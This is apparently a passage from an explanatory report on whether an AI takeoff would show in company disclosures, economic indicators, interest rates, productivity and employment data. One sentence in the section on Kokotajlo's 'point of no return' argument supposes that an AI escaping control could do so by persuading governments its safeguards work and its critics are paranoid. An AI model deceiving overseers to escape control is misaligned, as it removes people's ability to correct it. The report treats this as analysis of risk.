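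Cotra therefore wants more companies to follow OpenAI's example and publish their internal pretraining loss. Publishing at regular intervals instead of at product releases would help, because a company might keep its best model private during a takeoff. Mowshowitz thinks the figures would be useful even if nobody could compare them across companies, since a sudden change in a single company's trend is informative.

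To identify the cause, outsiders would need to know not just the scores but also how much computing power and human labour went into each improvement, and how much of the work AI did. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson asks companies to publish data on how much more efficient their algorithms become at different scales of training. The data would show whether progress depended on ever larger machines or could continue without them. Lorica plans to watch how much of the development work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

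Full access might still not settle the matter. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. So far, researchers with access have found it much easier to tell that progress has sped up than to explain why.

Companies also have a reason to withhold the most useful data. Anthropic told METR that it had removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's loss gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. A detailed account of what is speeding up AI research would give governments the best warning, but rival companies could also use it to speed up their own research.

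## Whether takeoff would show in economic data in time

AI companies can keep their research data private, but governments regularly publish figures on output, investment, jobs and electricity. Outsiders could watch these figures for signs of takeoff, but this helps only if the figures change while there is still time to react.

### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus made the best-known attempt to use economic data in this way. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he looked for signs that advances in computing and AI were about to make economic growth rise faster and faster.

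Cheap computing can't do this by itself, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily information can replace them. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, businesses shift towards the input that improves fastest, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, the slow-growing inputs take up more and more of the cost and hold growth back. In Nordhaus's model, output grows at a rate of

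*g* = *α*(*a* + *k*) + (1 − *α*)*n*

Here *α* is capital's share of income, *a* is how fast capital improves, *k* is how fast the capital stock grows, and *n* is how fast labour grows. As *α* approaches 1, labour stops affecting output growth, and faster output growth allows faster capital growth.

In a draft of the article, Nordhaus (2017) simulated an economy with constant labour, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. The draft applies six tests to American data up to about 2015:

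| Test | Why it should come with a singularity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Otherwise scarce labour limits growth | Unclear, as the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Output rises faster than hours worked | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines do more of the work | Yes, by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
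| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Computing capital improves and piles up quickly | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Businesses buy more of what improves fastest | Yes, but slowly |
| Productivity speeds up outside the IT industry | Better computers help their users, even if statisticians miss the improvement | No |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends and concluded that a singularity was about a century or more away. At the recent pace, capital's share would not reach 80% until around 2100, give or take twenty years.

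That date is weak evidence because he extended the trends at a constant pace, whereas a singularity would make them speed up. Most of his tests detect an acceleration only once it has begun, although he wrote in the introduction to the published article (reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus*, 2024) that they could give early warning. The main exception is the elasticity test, since the elasticity could in principle be above 1 long before growth changes, but that is the one test on which the data were inconclusive.

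### Stanford's tracker

Since 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab has run a monthly version of this exercise, now called the Transformation Tracker (originally the Takeoff Tracker). The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains the method. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests and added measures such as output growth, real interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12.

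The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it wasn't sure which way the ratio would move. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, but the lab thinks it would fall because each machine would eventually produce so much more.

For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how much the indicator normally strays from it. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019, assuming the indicator stayed around its 2010 level. The lab calls it mild evidence of transformation if the average of the past year is higher than 80% of the simulated paths, and strong evidence if it is higher than 95%.

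In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's June 2026 version, seven indicators were neutral, three mild and two strong. By 1 July, real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild, which gave:

| Strong | Mild | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Real interest rates | Output growth |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Computing equipment as a share of all equipment | Labour productivity growth |
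| | Software as a share of software and research | Total factor productivity growth |
| | Electricity generation | Energy consumption |
| | | Two measures of how much spending on a product ends up paying for capital |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. If nothing had changed since 2010, we would expect two or three of the 12 indicators to count as mild or strong by chance. Six did, but both strong indicators continue upward trends that began long before ChatGPT. They count as strong because the lab compares them with their 2010 level. If it compared them with their old trends, they would presumably be neutral.

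A boom in AI investment could also explain all four mild indicators, even if the investment never paid off. Companies that build data centres buy computing equipment and software and use electricity, and their borrowing pushes up interest rates. The productivity measures, which a boom would affect much less, show no break.

### What interest rates might reveal

Investors act on what they expect, so financial markets could react before the economy changes. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that real interest rates should already be high if transformative AI were close. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers would then have to offer more interest to attract money. Economists express this with the Ramsey relation, here with a term for extinction:

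*r* = *ρ* + *p* + *θg*

The real interest rate *r* depends on people's impatience *ρ*, the yearly chance of extinction *p*, expected growth in consumption *g*, and *θ*, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1. With no chance of extinction, the interest rate is 3% if growth is 2%, and 21% if growth is 20%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it is 8%.

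Because real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when they wrote, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong about it. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), examined how to use market prices to forecast the arrival of transformative AI.

The signal is much weaker if investors are unsure. Suppose they think growth might stay at 2% for ten years and then jump to 20% for twenty, and that otherwise it will stay at 2% throughout. With the same *ρ* and *θ* and no risk of extinction, the thirty-year rate would be:

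| Chance of the jump | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

Bond prices depend mostly on scenarios in which the owner will still need the money, so investors who gave explosive growth a 10% chance would barely change what they paid. Government borrowing or a change in inflation policy could easily hide a rise of 0.3 percentage points in interest rates. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but poor evidence that they have ruled it out.

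A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Its distribution also matters, because many bond buyers may not be the ones who get rich. The economist Caleb Maresca has built models with opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households that are wealthier when transformative AI arrives control more AI labour, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. In a newer model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), households differ from one another, and the safe interest rate falls to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%.

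The most direct evidence also goes against the simple theory. Andrews and Farboodi (*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, 2025) studied US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

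In the simplest model, this would mean that each release made investors expect slightly slower consumption growth or a lower risk of an extreme outcome. It seems odd that good news about AI would do either. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, including that AI could enrich people who save a lot, or make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. They can't tell which is right. They still conclude that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, since bonds have no direct connection to AI companies.

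The Stanford tracker counts rising interest rates as evidence of transformation, although rates have tended to fall after good news about AI. Until economists can explain why, a rise or fall in rates is hard to use as a warning.

### Why output could change too late

Even if a takeoff eventually raises output, it might be too late to act by then. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, written before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo argued that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thought this could easily come years before growth speeds up.

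AI must be cheap and widely used to speed up the whole economy, and businesses must also design products, build factories and overcome established competitors. Gaining political power with AI may require much less. A faction could afford an AI adviser that costs a million dollars a day to run, though nobody would use such a system for ordinary office work. An AI trying to escape control might only have to persuade governments that its safeguards worked and that its critics were paranoid. The important decisions could therefore be made while the economy was still growing at 3% a year, and growth could then jump to 300% without a period at 30%.

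Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world output was still on roughly the same trend as in antiquity. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Someone who had watched world output for signs of European dominance would have been at least 150 years late.

He admits that the argument isn't conclusive and that the point of no return could also come after growth speeds up. Christiano's view of takeoff suggests that slightly weaker AI would probably earn a lot of money before anyone lost control. But those earnings could be enormous for an AI company and still too small to show in world output. The colonial example also has a weakness, because anyone who counted ships, forts and trading posts in 1600 could have seen what was happening. The example is a strong argument against relying on total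 output, but not against using economic data at all.

The researcher John Wentworth has pointed out that growth statistics also hide the most dramatic changes. When a good becomes extremely cheap, statisticians give it less weight, so further increases in its production add little to measured growth. Suppose people spend 2% of their income on a good, and its production rises tenfold while its price falls by 95%. At the old prices, total output rises by 18%. At the new prices, it rises by less than 1%. If statisticians update the weights continuously, they will record a rise of about 3%.

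Nordhaus found that from 1929 to 2012, goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. If AI made legal advice or software almost free, people's lives could change a lot while measured growth depended mainly on housing, health care and other things that were still expensive. But if robots built houses and power stations much faster, that would show up in the statistics, because people spend a lot on those things.

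### How long a rise takes to detect

Growth also varies from year to year for ordinary reasons, so even a real rise takes time to confirm. Suppose annual growth has a known average and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and that each year is independent. An analyst wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of *d* points. The number of years needed is

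*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 1.5 / *d*)²

which gives:

| Rise in annual growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 56 |
| 1 point | 14 |
| 2 points | 3.5 |
| 3 points | 1.5 |

Real data would be harder to use than this example, because good and bad years come in runs and nobody knows the true average growth rate. Economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s also rises by one percentage point if they assume rapid AI progress. If they are right, it might take more than a decade of data to confirm that AI had changed growth.

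Explosive growth would be obvious much sooner, but perhaps not soon enough. If AI added half a percentage point to growth in the first year and its contribution doubled every year, this test would need about four years of data. AI would by then be adding four points a year, and eight the year after. In a takeoff that lasted a year, as in *AI 2027*, analysts would have at most one annual figure.

Detecting a rise also doesn't reveal its cause. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, and economists disagree about why. After officials revised the figures sharply upwards, Imas concluded in March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that AI's effects were starting to show. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the improvement mostly began before generative AI could have caused it. An Economist article, reprinted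 in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, points to stricter immigration policy, which raises average productivity by removing workers from farming and construction.

### Faster signals

Narrower measures could react sooner. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, describe the usual order for a major new technology. It gets better and cheaper, businesses then invest in it and adopt it, and only later do productivity and employment change across the economy. In July 2026 they thought the evidence fitted a "buildout phase". These are recent readings of the main signals:

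| Signal | Reading in 2026 | When it moves | Would an investment boom alone move it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction and computer purchases | Growing rapidly (July) | Before the computers are in use | Yes |
| Electricity generation | Growing slightly faster than usual (July) | When data centres start running | Yes |
| AI companies' revenue | $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic (July) | When customers start paying | Partly |
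| Jobs for young workers in exposed occupations | 19% gap (August) | When employers change their hiring | Not directly |
| Productivity in the information sector | Growing much faster than usual (October) | After businesses learn to use AI well | Less |
| Productivity in the whole economy | No break from recent levels (July) | Last | Less |

Investment is an early indicator because companies have to build data centres before they can use them. But it reflects what investors expect, and they could be wrong. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, finds economists divided on the question. Investment also raises measured growth during construction and can raise prices, and both could happen in a bubble. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, though imported equipment offset much of this in some quarters. Carollo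 and colleagues found that price rises for memory chips, software and similar goods were large enough to raise overall inflation.

Revenue is better evidence that AI is useful, because customers have to keep paying. Some of that revenue comes from the boom, though, since start-ups spend their investors' money on AI services. The two companies' $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US output. If revenue tripled every year, it would take a little over three years to reach 10% of output, so explosive growth could appear in revenue well before it appeared in total output.

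AI use is widespread but often shallow. According to a tracker cited in The Nightly, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms used AI little or not at all. Counting users can miss the change that matters for takeoff, when businesses go from using AI for occasional help to giving it whole jobs.

Employment may be the most useful of the slower signals. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 firms. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2% a year in the least exposed. By April 2026 the gap had reached about 18%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen revised their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August with more data, and the Lab now puts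 the gap at 19%.

A 19% shortfall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations would barely show in national figures. That age group held only about 7% of the jobs in the payroll sample. If about 38% of them worked in the most exposed occupations, as in the whole sample, the shortfall would cut total employment by about half a percent. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by 1.1% a year.

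The cause is also disputed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reviews a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found the same age pattern, but no link to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the pattern after controlling for remote work and interest rates and excluding technology companies. If the gap kept widening and spread to older workers, it would be harder to explain without AI. The lab already sees faint signs of the gap among workers up to age 34.

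Productivity in particular industries could settle some of these disputes, but the evidence is mixed. In October, the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reported that the sector's productivity had grown much faster than usual since the arrival of generative AI. Soto and colleagues saw no clear change in a broader group of exposed industries, which also includes finance and professional services. The information sector produces roughly a twentieth of US output, so even if its productivity grew ten percentage points faster, national productivity growth would rise by only about half a point. By the earlier calculation, a rise of that size could take 56 years to confirm in national data, so it makes sense to watch the industries separately.

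A takeoff that happened mostly inside AI companies might not show up in any of these signals. In a software-only singularity, investment and electricity use needn't change. Revenue would stay flat if a company kept its best model for its own research, and could fall if the company shifted computers from serving customers to running experiments. Other employers couldn't replace workers with an unreleased model. Customers might notice only that AI services had become scarcer or more expensive, as in an ordinary chip shortage.
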